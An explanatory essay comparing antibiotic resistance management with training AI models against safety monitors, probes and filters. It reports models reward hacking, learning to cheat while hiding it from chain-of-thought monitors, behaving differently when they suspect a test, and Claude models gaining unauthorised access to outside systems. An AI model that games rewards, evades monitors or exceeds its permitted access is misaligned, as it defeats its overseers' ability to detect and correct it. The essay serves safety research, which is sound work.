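# What antibiotic stewardship suggests about rotating and combining AI safety checks

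## How treatment selects for resistance and training selects for evasion

Antibiotic stewardship is the organised effort to cure the patients who need antibiotics now while keeping the drugs effective for patients years later. Hospitals and health services practise it because bacteria evolve resistance, a heritable ability to survive a treatment that used to kill them. According to *Five rules for resistance management in the antibiotic apocalypse* (Raymond, 2019), resistance to a new drug can become widespread within two or three years. Farmers have the same problem with insects and weeds, and pesticide resistance brought the cotton industry close to collapse in several countries in the late 1970s and 1980s. Growers responded by spraying less and varying their methods, and Raymond wants medicine to do the same.

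Companies that develop language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, face a similar problem. They run automated checks to find or block unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a task or deceiving a user. If they also use a check's results to train the model, the training can favour unwanted behaviour that the check misses. Evasion means unwanted behaviour that continues after a check stops flagging it, whether or not anything in the model aims to conceal it.

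Some researchers have drawn parts of this comparison. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that an equation from evolutionary biology describes how training changes a model's behaviour. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) applies lessons from antibiotic resistance to populations of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. But most pairings of particular medical tools with particular AI checks are inferences.

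### How bacteria become resistant

Bacteria differ genetically before treatment begins. Some differences come from mutation, a copying error in a bacterium's own DNA. Others come from gene transfer, in which a bacterium picks up DNA from a neighbour, often on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that can pass between species. A few of these variants can survive a given antibiotic. Raymond uses an illustrative figure of one resistant cell in a million for the tuberculosis drug rifampicin, so an infection of a billion cells would contain about a thousand resistant ones before the first dose. The drug kills the susceptible cells, which gives the resistant ones an advantage called selection pressure. The resistant cells multiply into the space left behind, and their descendants inherit the resistance.

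The speed of selection depends on which variants are present at the start. *Mixed strain pathogen populations accelerate the evolution of antibiotic resistance in patients* reports on people carrying *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that mostly infects those with weakened defences. Resistance rose quickly in patients who carried several strains, because treatment favoured a strain that was already resistant. In patients with a single strain, resistance appeared only sporadically because it required a new mutation.

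Combining drugs works well against resistance that arises inside one patient. *Bacterial evolution during human infection* recounts how tuberculosis became resistant during treatment so predictably that doctors developed regimens of several drugs at once. A cell that survives one drug will very probably die from another. Raymond regards such combinations as the most effective strategy wherever resistance comes mainly from new mutations and transmission matters little, as in tuberculosis and HIV.

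Resistance that spreads between patients is harder to manage. Many of the worst hospital bacteria are commensals, which usually live harmlessly in the gut or nose but occasionally cause dangerous infections. They are exposed to every antibiotic their host takes for any other complaint. A course of treatment can cure a chest infection and still leave behind resistant gut bacteria, which then spread to the patient in the next bed. Curing the patient therefore does not end the selection. *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* (Blanquart, 2019) explains that mathematical models of this process suggest reducing transmission and adjusting how doctors prescribe several drugs across a hospital. The models have had more trouble accounting for resistance in the wider community. In the model in *The evolution of antibiotic resistance in a structured host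 population*, treating people less often lowers resistance more than shortening each course does. The hospital remedy of fewer courses overall therefore partly conflicts with the remedy for the tuberculosis patient, which is more drugs at once.

### What stewardship consists of

Stewardship usually begins with restriction. Doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics, prefer drugs that act on a narrow range of bacteria, and reserve some drugs for infections that nothing else cures. They also choose the dose and the length of the course. They can use combination (one patient gets several drugs at once), cycling (everyone switches from one drug to another on a schedule) or mixing (different patients get different drugs over the same period). Laboratories run susceptibility tests to find out which drugs still kill a patient's bacteria, and hospitals use hygiene and screening to limit transmission. Farmers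 also use refuges, areas they leave untreated so that susceptible insects survive and breed.

These tools rest on different assumptions. Cycling depends on resistance being a disadvantage when the drug is absent, so that resistant bacteria dwindle while it is off the schedule. Combination requires that no single change in the bacteria can defeat all the drugs used. Nearly every approach works better while resistance is still rare. Raymond finds few proven ways to reduce resistance once it is common, and no drug or programme that has proved resistance-proof.

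### How training favours answers that a check misses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to the same prompt, and a program or a second model gives each a score called the reward. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common version of the method, compares each answer with the others in its group. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the group has no effect on the model.

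The reward is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. Reward hacking occurs when a model exploits a flaw in the reward to earn it without doing what the developer intended. A coding model, for example, might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Rosu and Wang trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under their first reward schemes, the auditor fabricated alarming findings or reported conclusions it had not established.

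One response is to include a check in the reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest a reward equal to the task score minus λ times a score for the unwanted trait, where λ sets the size of the penalty. This works as intended if the trait score catches every instance of the trait, but real checks miss some. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out more generally that each component added to a reward gives the model one more thing to exploit.

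An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 50% of a model's answers to programming tasks are honest attempts, 45% are cheats that a monitor flags, and 5% are cheats that it misses. A program that passes the tests earns 1 point. Cheats always pass, while honest attempts pass 60% of the time. The developer subtracts 0.8 points from every flagged answer, so the average reward is 0.6 for an honest attempt, 0.2 for a flagged cheat and 1 for an unflagged cheat. Suppose also that each update multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its average reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

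| Updates | Honest | Flagged cheating | Unflagged cheating | All cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 68% | 20% | 11% | 32% |
| 2 | 73% | 7% | 20% | 27% |
| 3 | 67% | 2% | 31% | 33% |
| 5 | 44% | under 1% | 56% | 56% |

The penalty favours both honest answers and unflagged cheating, because both score better than cheating that the monitor catches. The model improves for two updates, but by then flagged cheating has nearly gone, and unflagged cheating starts to replace honest answers because it scores higher. A developer who watched only the monitor would see steady progress throughout. The penalty still helped, because cheating would have reached about 93% by the fifth update without it.

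The outcome depends on how often honest attempts pass the tests. If they always passed, they would receive the same reward as unflagged cheats, the two kinds would keep their starting ratio of ten to one, and cheating would settle at about 9%. The starting shares matter too. If the model had produced no unflagged cheating, the updates would have had none to reinforce. Soubki and colleagues likewise find in a small simulation that a trait can neither grow nor shrink if no available answer displays it. A real language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability, so in practice a behaviour is absent when it is too rare to appear among the samples. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers this as a reason why many current models probably finish training without some kinds of reward hacking that the reward would favour.

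The rule of multiplying and rescaling is a simplification, but the bookkeeping behind it is exact. Let s be 1 for an answer with some trait and 0 for an answer without it, and let ω be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Soubki and colleagues derive that the change in the trait's average level is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

which is the Price equation, published by the geneticist George Price in 1970. The covariance term is selection: a trait spreads if the answers that display it are the ones gaining probability, whatever the reason. In the table's first update, unflagged cheats grow by a factor of 1/0.44, or about 2.27, and so go from 5% to 11.4%. The covariance is that rise of 6.4 percentage points. The other term covers changes in the trait score of the same answer. It is zero for a trait that anyone can read off the text, since a cheating answer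 is a cheating answer whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for a trait measured inside the model, because an update may alter how the model represents the same thing, and a measuring instrument fitted earlier may then drift out of true with no change in behaviour.

In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each question came with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on the correct answer. When the hints were right at least half the time, some of the trained models followed almost every wrong hint (one run in three with hints that were right 50% of the time, two in three at 75% and at 90%). This did not happen when hints were right a quarter of the time or less. Deference to the user was never rewarded directly, but it spread because it was correlated with reward, and the Price equation accounted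 for the change to within 0.016. Being missed by a monitor can spread in the same way once the monitor's score is part of the reward, although the experiment did not test that. Soubki and colleagues also acknowledge that the equation explains changes after the fact and does not forecast them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, presents a related framework for measuring the particular training pressures that make a trait more common.

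The worry predates this mathematics. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad ones that are harder to detect. The post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes this warning but cautiously favours using some detectors in training. CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) is about safety penalties that select for concealed misbehaviour.

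Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, produced a result close to the table's last row in an actual model. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on short programming problems, showing it one test per problem and keeping other tests hidden. An answer counted as cheating if it passed the visible test and failed a hidden one. With no monitor in the reward, 98% of final answers cheated. In six further runs, they penalised the model according to how early in its reasoning it settled on its final answer, a sign of cheating in this setting. All six runs ended with a median monitor score of zero, but the model cheated on 9 to 16% of answers in three of them and on 88 to 94% in the other three. Only the hidden tests distinguished the two groups. Under each version of the penalty, runs that differed only in their random seed landed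 in both groups. Six runs of one small model are thin evidence about how often each outcome occurs. The runs also used a very weak KL penalty, a term that holds a model close to a reference version of itself, and a stronger one might have changed how many runs landed in each group.

### Where a check can enter training

Safety checks include monitors, probes and filters. A monitor is a model or program that reads another model's outputs, actions or written reasoning and flags misbehaviour. A probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of deception or other problems in a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while producing an answer. A filter is a classifier that blocks a model's inputs or outputs. Developers often train filters on attacks found by a red team, a group of testers who try to break the system.

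In reinforcement learning, developers can use either a monitor or a probe to penalise each sampled answer, as in the example above. Because a probe is a mathematical function of the activations, they can also add its score to the quantity that training minimises, so that each update acts directly on the activations. Zhou and Tao used a probe in both ways at once, and in all three runs the model cheated on at least 95% of answers. This is little evidence about evasion, because a check can also fail when it never measures anything during training. They had validated the probe at one position in the text but read it at another during training, and its score was at its floor from the first recorded step.

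A gentler option is to discard flagged answers before the update and train on the rest. The update then doesn't directly penalize flagged cheating, but it still weighs honest answers against unflagged cheats by their reward, and in the invented example it would still favor the cheats.

Developers can also apply a check before any reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers, and a monitor, a probe or a filter could sort those examples first. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that removing bad examples frequently works poorly. Two of the unwanted traits they studied in Google's Gemini, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test scenario, came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write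 the answers removed the traits, but dropping the prompts did not. An unwanted trait can therefore get past a filter without any selection for evasion.

A developer can instead keep a check out of training and use it only to judge the finished model. The check then puts no pressure on individual answers, but retraining the model until it passes brings some of that pressure back. Filters are mostly used after a model's public release, when human attackers, rather than the model, adapt to them.

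### Which parts of medicine correspond to which parts of training

A single training run resembles an infection in one patient. The variants are all answers sampled from one model, and none arrive from outside. If medicine is a guide, that setting favours combining checks. When behaviour passes from model to model, as it did from the teachers in Engels and Nanda's study, the process resembles spread between patients. *Interactive Alignment* compares the text, code and files that can carry a strategy between agents with no shared lineage to plasmids. Selection also continues after training. In two cases from *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a customer gives the next job to the agent that completed the last one, and a platform cuts off an agent that breaks a rule. For these settings, the medical advice is to reduce exposure and transmission, though the results are less certain.

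Antibiotic dose corresponds only partly to the size of a training penalty. A higher dose leaves fewer mutations that are enough for survival, but a heavier penalty lowers the average reward only for cheats that the check catches at least some of the time. In the invented example, a cheat that the monitor flagged 30% of the time would earn 0.76 on average under the penalty of 0.8, more than an honest answer's 0.6. Under a penalty of 2, it would earn 0.4, less than the honest answer.

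The refuge is a weaker analogy. Refuges work in farming because susceptible insects from the untreated area mate with resistant survivors, and many of the offspring are susceptible, but sampled answers don't mate. In every pair, the two sides also differ because a training update changes a single set of parameters, while a drug kills some organisms in a population and spares others.

| Medicine or farming | Nearest AI counterpart | How well the pair holds |
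|---|---|---|
| Drug | A check whose verdicts feed the reward or select the training data | Fairly well. The drug does the killing itself, while a check only labels answers and the update suppresses them. |
| Dose | The size of the penalty, together with the chance that the check flags the answer | Doubtful. No penalty reaches an answer that the check always misses. |
| Pathogen | The unwanted behaviour, as a group among all the answers a model might give | Fairly well. Soubki and colleagues also treat prompts with their answers as members of a population. |
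| Resistance | Evasion | Well, where the evading answers already exist and training multiplies them. |
| Refuge | Training samples that no check scores | Very doubtful. Nothing corresponds to interbreeding. |
| Susceptibility test | A trial of the check against known misbehaviour, or a separate test of behaviour such as Zhou and Tao's hidden tests | Fairly well. A laboratory can grow the patient's own bacteria, while a developer may have no examples of what the check misses. |

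## The case for using checks sparingly and holding some in reserve

An antibiotic selects for resistance only where people use it, so the most direct way to keep it working is to use it less. The matching advice for AI developers is to train against few checks and keep at least one out of training. Developers use the held-out check only for evaluation, so the model is never rewarded for getting past it. The AI researchers who defend this policy base their argument on how optimisation works, not on medicine, so the comparison with restricted drugs is an inference.

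### Restricted and reserve antibiotics

According to One Health Trust (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) sorts antibiotics into three groups. Access drugs are the first choice for common infections. Watch drugs are more likely to drive resistance, so doctors should use them more cautiously. Reserve drugs are a last resort for severe infections with drug-resistant bacteria. In 2024 the UN General Assembly agreed that Access drugs should make up 70% of human antibiotic use by 2030. WHO data for 2022 put Access drugs at 52.7% of use and Watch drugs at 45.3% (ContagionLive, 2025).

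A newer analysis compared actual and optimal antibiotic use in 186 countries and regions. According to ContagionLive's *Global Study Gauges Actual and Optimal Antibiotic Use* (2026), most regions use more antibiotics than they should, particularly antibiotics with a high potential for resistance. High-income regions use more than low-income ones although they need less.

Drugs reserved for infections that resist everything else can also fail to reach patients because local hospitals don't stock them. WHO (2026) surveyed countries in its African region about two Reserve drugs, ceftazidime-avibactam and cefiderocol, and found that missing national registration, high cost and low availability in the public sector limited access to both. WHO does not list stewardship rules among the causes, and it suggests faster registration of both Watch and Reserve drugs.

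### What stewardship programmes do to resistance

Abdel Hadi, Eltayeb and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Hospital Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs*, give these programmes three aims: appropriate prescribing, fewer adverse events and control of resistance. A programme can achieve appropriate prescribing without controlling resistance, and the evidence is stronger for prescribing. Zay Ya, Win and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs and Antibiotic Use Globally*, pooled 52 studies with more than 1.7 million patients and found that stewardship programmes were associated with lower antibiotic use, both overall and in the Watch group. That result does not show whether resistance changed.

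Studies that measured resistance directly give a mixed picture. *Context-specific impact of antimicrobial stewardship on antibiotic use and antibiotic resistance* covers a 12-month programme in two provincial hospitals in Viet Nam. In each hospital four wards took part and four served as controls. The first hospital cut antibiotic use by about 96 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days, with a wide margin of error (11 to 181). The second showed no overall change, although its use of some drugs declined. Resistance moved in both directions:

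- *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, became less resistant to two classes of antibiotic in both hospitals.
- Resistance to carbapenems, a class of powerful broad-spectrum drugs, fell among *Klebsiella* bacteria in the first hospital and rose in the second.
- *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* became more resistant to carbapenems in the first hospital and to several other drugs in the second.

A Colombian study is more encouraging but has a weaker design. *Impact of antimicrobial stewardship programs on antibiotic consumption and antimicrobial resistance* follows four institutions for two years before and two years after their programmes began. Antibiotic use had been rising before the programmes and fell afterwards. Rising trends in three kinds of resistant bacteria also reversed. Because the study compares earlier and later periods, other changes in those hospitals at about the same time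 could have contributed to these results.

We would expect resistance to follow prescribing only loosely, because so much of it spreads between patients. Resistant strains do not always decline once doctors stop using a drug. A year may also be too short to see an effect.

About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to antibiotics in 2023, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). RTTNews' *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics globally* reports that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40% of the pairs of bacterium and drug that WHO monitors. European health agencies had aimed to cut resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae* infections by 5%, but according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections*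 (2026), they rose by about 72% between 2019 and 2025.

These totals are poor evidence against stewardship, because much of the world has yet to practise it. In WHO's 2026 survey, 173 countries reported having a national plan on resistance, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries reported a plan that had the necessary funding and was fully implemented. The medical record therefore suggests that restricting antibiotics reliably reduces their use and sometimes reduces resistance.

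### Why some researchers would keep checks out of training

Yudkowsky's 2022 warning about detectors of bad thoughts ends with a general rule: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why.

In a 2025 passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers may train on a model's final output but should never train on the method by which the model reached it, or on the technique they use to inspect that method, because they would be "training the AI to obfuscate its thinking". He calls such training the most forbidden technique. The researcher John Wentworth goes further and objects to training on outputs too, because rewarding answers that look good also rewards bad answers that look good, and the problems that remain are harder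 to find.

The best-known evidence comes from Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), who trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it when a monitor detected cheating in its chain of thought. The model learned to cheat without making this obvious in its chain of thought.

Bronson Schoen, another AI safety researcher, instead argues that "the core load bearing idea IMO is having a held out detector". Schoen cares most about keeping an independent check. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its chain of thought and then its activations. But if the developer trains directly on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no further check to tell whether the model has improved or its activations have become misleading.

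Schoen also worries that if a technique appears to fix reward hacking, companies will probably adopt it unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment. Schoen thinks they should instead have evidence that a technique is safe before using it.

A held-out check is more like a laboratory test than a Reserve drug. Doctors save a Reserve drug to treat future patients. The equivalent of treatment here is adding the held-out check to the reward, and once a developer does that, the check is no longer a trustworthy measure of that model. Looking at the check's results doesn't cause this problem as long as nothing in training responds to them.

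Keeping a check out of training takes care. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought of two of its models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, and suggests that this may have taught them to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

A check can lose value even while it is held in reserve. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* lists several ways this can happen. The main training objective may already reward something very similar to the test, and the internet text a model learns from may contain examples of the test. Training can also build the skills needed to defeat a test the model has never encountered. The nearest medical equivalent is cross-resistance, in which one change protects a bacterium against several drugs, including some the patient has never taken.

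Using checks sparingly has a downside in AI safety too. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, half of the runs with a monitor penalty ended up cheating far less than the model trained without one. A developer who saves every check for evaluation will learn more about the model's behavior but lose this chance to improve it.

### Discarding models that fail a test

Matt MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), uses an example to show how much depends on where the check enters. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one whose aims match what its developers intend. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Of 1,000 models trained on randomly chosen ideas, these numbers would be typical:

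| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Suppose the developer trains a model, tests it at the end, throws it away if it fails and starts again with another idea. The first model to pass is a random draw from the 180 that pass, and 90 of those are aligned, so it has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change to a misaligned model's parameters can turn a fail into a pass. Training will then probably make that change, so nearly every model passes and only 10% are aligned, the same share as with no test. The 50% follows arithmetically from the set-up, but the 10% is, as MacDermott acknowledges, a judgement about what training would do.

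The post also gives an example that doesn't involve AI. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and anyone who can very probably speaks French. Bob puts the sentence and the prize on a poster in advance. People who don't speak French look up the translation, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anybody else in the street.

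MacDermott concedes that the method would work poorly from a worse starting point. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, discarding failures raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. The method is also expensive, because only 18% of models pass with the original numbers, so a developer would need between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that passes.

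*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* is a direct reply, and it starts from Bayes' rule in the form that uses odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models) × odds of alignment before the test

In MacDermott's example this is 9 × 1/9, or even odds. Training against the test usually shrinks the first factor, because more misaligned models learn to pass, but it may enlarge the second by producing more aligned models. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, it would beat discarding models that fail, even if the test became worthless in the process. According to the reply, such a gain is most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake a pass and its values may still be easy to shape. A company that can afford only one run may have to release a model even if it fails,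 so it should care most about getting the first attempt right.

Nobody has measured how much training on a serious test changes either factor in a frontier model. MacDermott's distinction between training and testing is still valid despite the reply, but it doesn't show that holding a test back is always better.

### How repeated discarding becomes selection

MacDermott's 50% holds however many models the developer discards, provided that each attempt is independent. But real attempts have a lot in common, because the same people think up the ideas and use similar data and methods. A comment on MacDermott's post makes this point, and the reply develops it.

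Suppose instead that there is an even chance that none of the ideas works and an even chance that 20% of them do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying until something passes will end up with a passing model even if no idea works. Of the models that pass this way, 69% are aligned if 20% of ideas work and none are if no idea works, so the overall chance is about 35%. A model that passes after ten failures has only about a 19% chance of being aligned, because ten failures are strong evidence that none of the ideas works.

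So far the test has affected only which model the developer keeps. Selection in the full sense begins when the developer uses each result to decide what to try next, adjusting and rerunning recipes that nearly passed and dropping those that failed badly. Whatever helped a recipe pass then carries over to its successors, including anything that makes misalignment harder to detect. In Price equation terms, being missed by the test now covaries with survival. MacDermott accepts that developers normally work this way and that they can overfit to a test they never trained on, but says that in practice this is much less of a problem than overfitting to the training objective. One likely reason is that the pressure applies less often. A developer might act on a verdict about a whole run a few dozen times, whereas reinforcement learning can apply a check to every sampled answer.

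The same thing can happen to one model that its developer keeps modifying. Suppose it goes through 50 updates, each with a 2% chance of making it misaligned. A test catches 90% of the bad updates, and the developer reverses those. If the test never catches misalignment that it missed the first time, the final model has about a 10% chance of being misaligned, compared with about 64% without the test. But every version the developer kept passed the test, including any misaligned ones.

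Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal simulated this process in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* with a population of 10,000 AI agents. All started out aligned, but each had its own probability of becoming misaligned at every step, and each would be either detectable or undetectable if it did. The simulation replaced the detectable misaligned agents with aligned ones whose properties came from the current population, while the undetectable ones accumulated.

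The decline was slower than one might expect, roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. Most agents that drifted quickly were caught and removed, leaving a population that drifted slowly. When the population started with fewer slow drifters, more hidden misalignment built up before the decline levelled off.

Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis of inevitable drift is probably false for today's language-model agents but could fit more powerful ones better. They mention DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained without any effort to make it harmless or honest, whose written reasoning nonetheless appears mostly benign.

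### How anyone notices that a check has failed

A laboratory can test whether an antibiotic has stopped working by growing bacteria from the patient, exposing them to the drug at several concentrations and checking whether they keep growing. The test measures the drug's effect directly and usually takes a few days at most.

Many health systems still cannot do this routinely. In WHO's 2026 survey, only 36% of countries reported a national reference laboratory equipped to test the selected bacteria and fungi, against a target of 80% by 2030. Surveillance, the systematic collection of such results, has similar gaps. According to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide*, 48% of countries sent no data to WHO's surveillance system in 2023, and about half of those that did could not produce reliable data. The countries with the worst resistance problems were among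 those with the least capacity to measure resistance.

AI checks face a more basic difficulty. Evasion is by definition what a check misses, so a developer needs another source of truth to find it. Zhou and Tao used hidden tests, which worked as that source because a program either solves a problem or doesn't. There is no equally clear test for deception. *Misalignment classifiers* explains that intentional misalignment depends on more than the transcript. An agent that fails a test of dangerous abilities by mistake may produce the same transcript as one that fails on purpose. Some cases are still clear, such as an agent that tampers with the scoring program when its job was to improve a solution.

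Developers therefore combine automated searches with human review. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, built a monitor to count attempts to cheat in its evaluations and tested it on examples that people had found by hand. UK AISI still treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

A request from outside a company can expose what its own search missed. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered the gap while preparing material requested by METR, an outside evaluator. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, in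 which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first stage, found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Random audits are more systematic, but what they can prove depends on the number of samples. Suppose auditors examine n randomly chosen answers and find no misbehaviour. If the true rate of misbehaviour is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. So after 1,000 clean samples, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 3,000 bad answers per million. To lower that limit to one in a million, auditors would need about three million clean samples.

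Even this assumes that the auditors recognise all the misbehaviour they see. If they spot only half of it, the limit for 1,000 samples doubles to 0.6%. If they rely on a check that the model has learned to evade, clean samples set no limit, however many there are.

### Models that suspect a test

Audits and held-out checks also depend on the model behaving the same way when it is tested as it does elsewhere. Unlike bacteria, which can't tell a laboratory dish from a patient, language models can increasingly tell an evaluation from real use, or at least consider the possibility that they are being evaluated. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

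UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) says that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of episodes in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind the institute's post, that some of the decline came faster than they had expected.

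A model may wonder whether it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure closer to behaviour, based on whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice the model made. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic's investigators judged that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without that estimate, a good result could mean that the model is well behaved or that it behaves well only when it expects a test.

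Training can make models aware that they are being tested even when nobody trains against a check. OpenAI found that reasoning about the test situation increased in o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. It also says this awareness has already affected alignment test results. Holding a check in reserve does not solve this, because a check can flag only misbehaviour that happens while it is running.

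One partial remedy is to make the test look like ordinary work. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a simulation of real use in which models showed about as much evaluation awareness as they do after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, its forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's figures in 8 of 11 comparisons, and more accurate than forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts in all four comparisons. There were few comparisons, and the rule of three still limits what the simulation can show about rare misbehaviour.

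### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and a co-author of the study of SFT filters, thinks the case for abstinence would also count against ordinary training. In a passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Nanda argues that all training optimises the model towards some proxy for the desired behaviour, such as a human rater's approval or a set of programming tests. By current convention, training on behaviour is acceptable, training on the chain of thought is bad, and few people bother with the internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently from behaviour and says "this depends on empirical facts we don't yet know".

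Nanda also sees a benefit, because developers may find it easier to specify some goals through a model's internals than through its answers. For example, they may want the model to do the right thing for the right reason, and not only because it knows that someone is watching. Behavioural tests handle this second concern, which involves evaluation awareness, badly.

Nanda replies to Schoen's point about held-out detectors that interpretability includes many tools, and some may still work after training breaks others. If training defeats a linear probe, which looks for a simple pattern in the activations, a more complex probe may still work. If it defeats every probe for one concept, probes for other concepts may survive. Nanda admits that all of these tools might turn out to be fragile, and considers it a priority to find out. But evidence of concealment would not be enough to settle the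 matter, because critics would also have to show that the training had failed at its purpose or had broken an important tool. In Nanda's view, the chain of thought is clearly important, but researchers have yet to show that reading a model's internals achieves much beyond detecting misuse.

Nanda and Schoen disagree about how likely training against one detection tool is to damage the others. The disagreement is narrow, since Nanda does not propose to use up every check and Schoen does not object to all training on proxies. A developer could test this by training against one detection method and then measuring how well several others still find the remaining misbehaviour. Without that measurement, Nanda can only hope that other probes still work, and Schoen's held-out detector may be less independent than it looks.

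*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes that developers decide in advance which checks to train on and which to save, and choose them so that they fail in different ways. The post also describes work by Kaufmann and colleagues that could help developers choose. They found that a reward on the chain of thought made it less informative when it conflicted with the reward on the final answer. Their framework predicts no such harm when the two rewards are unrelated.

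The post also recommends different responses to faults depending on how serious they are. It is fairly favorable to training against careless work and reward hacking, which are common and often visible. If developers catch a model scheming, or deliberately and covertly working against them, the post recommends that they probably just not deploy it.

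## The case for combining checks

A developer who holds checks in reserve trains the model against fewer of them. Doctors treating tuberculosis instead give four drugs at once, because a bacterium that survives one drug will very probably die from another. The same reasoning favours training a model against several checks, as long as the checks miss different things. AI researchers who study combined checks argue from statistics and experiments, not from medicine, so this comparison is again an inference.

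### Why double mutants are rare

Suppose resistance to drug A arises once in every 100 million cell divisions, and resistance to drug B equally often. An infection that grows from one bacterium to a billion goes through about a billion divisions, so about ten mutants resistant to each drug arise before treatment begins, and either drug alone would leave survivors. The chance that a single division produces both mutations is (1 in 100 million)², or 10⁻¹⁶. Over a billion divisions, the expected number of double mutants is 10⁻⁷, or one in every ten million patients.

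The multiplication is valid only if the drugs attack the bacterium in different ways, so that no single mutation protects against both. Both drugs must also reach every bacterium at an effective concentration. Raymond adds that they should persist in the body for similar lengths of time. If one disappears sooner, the bacteria are exposed only to the other. Finally, the strain that starts the infection should not already resist either drug. A patient who catches a strain that resists A is in effect taking only B, and the infection will contain about ten bacteria that also survive B.

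A hidden common cause can also make the calculation wrong. *Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics* gives mutation rates of 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ per division for resistance to rifampicin and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for resistance to nalidixic acid, another antibiotic. Their product is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. But some bacteria have a genetic defect that raises both mutation rates 80-fold, so the product rises 6,400-fold, to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

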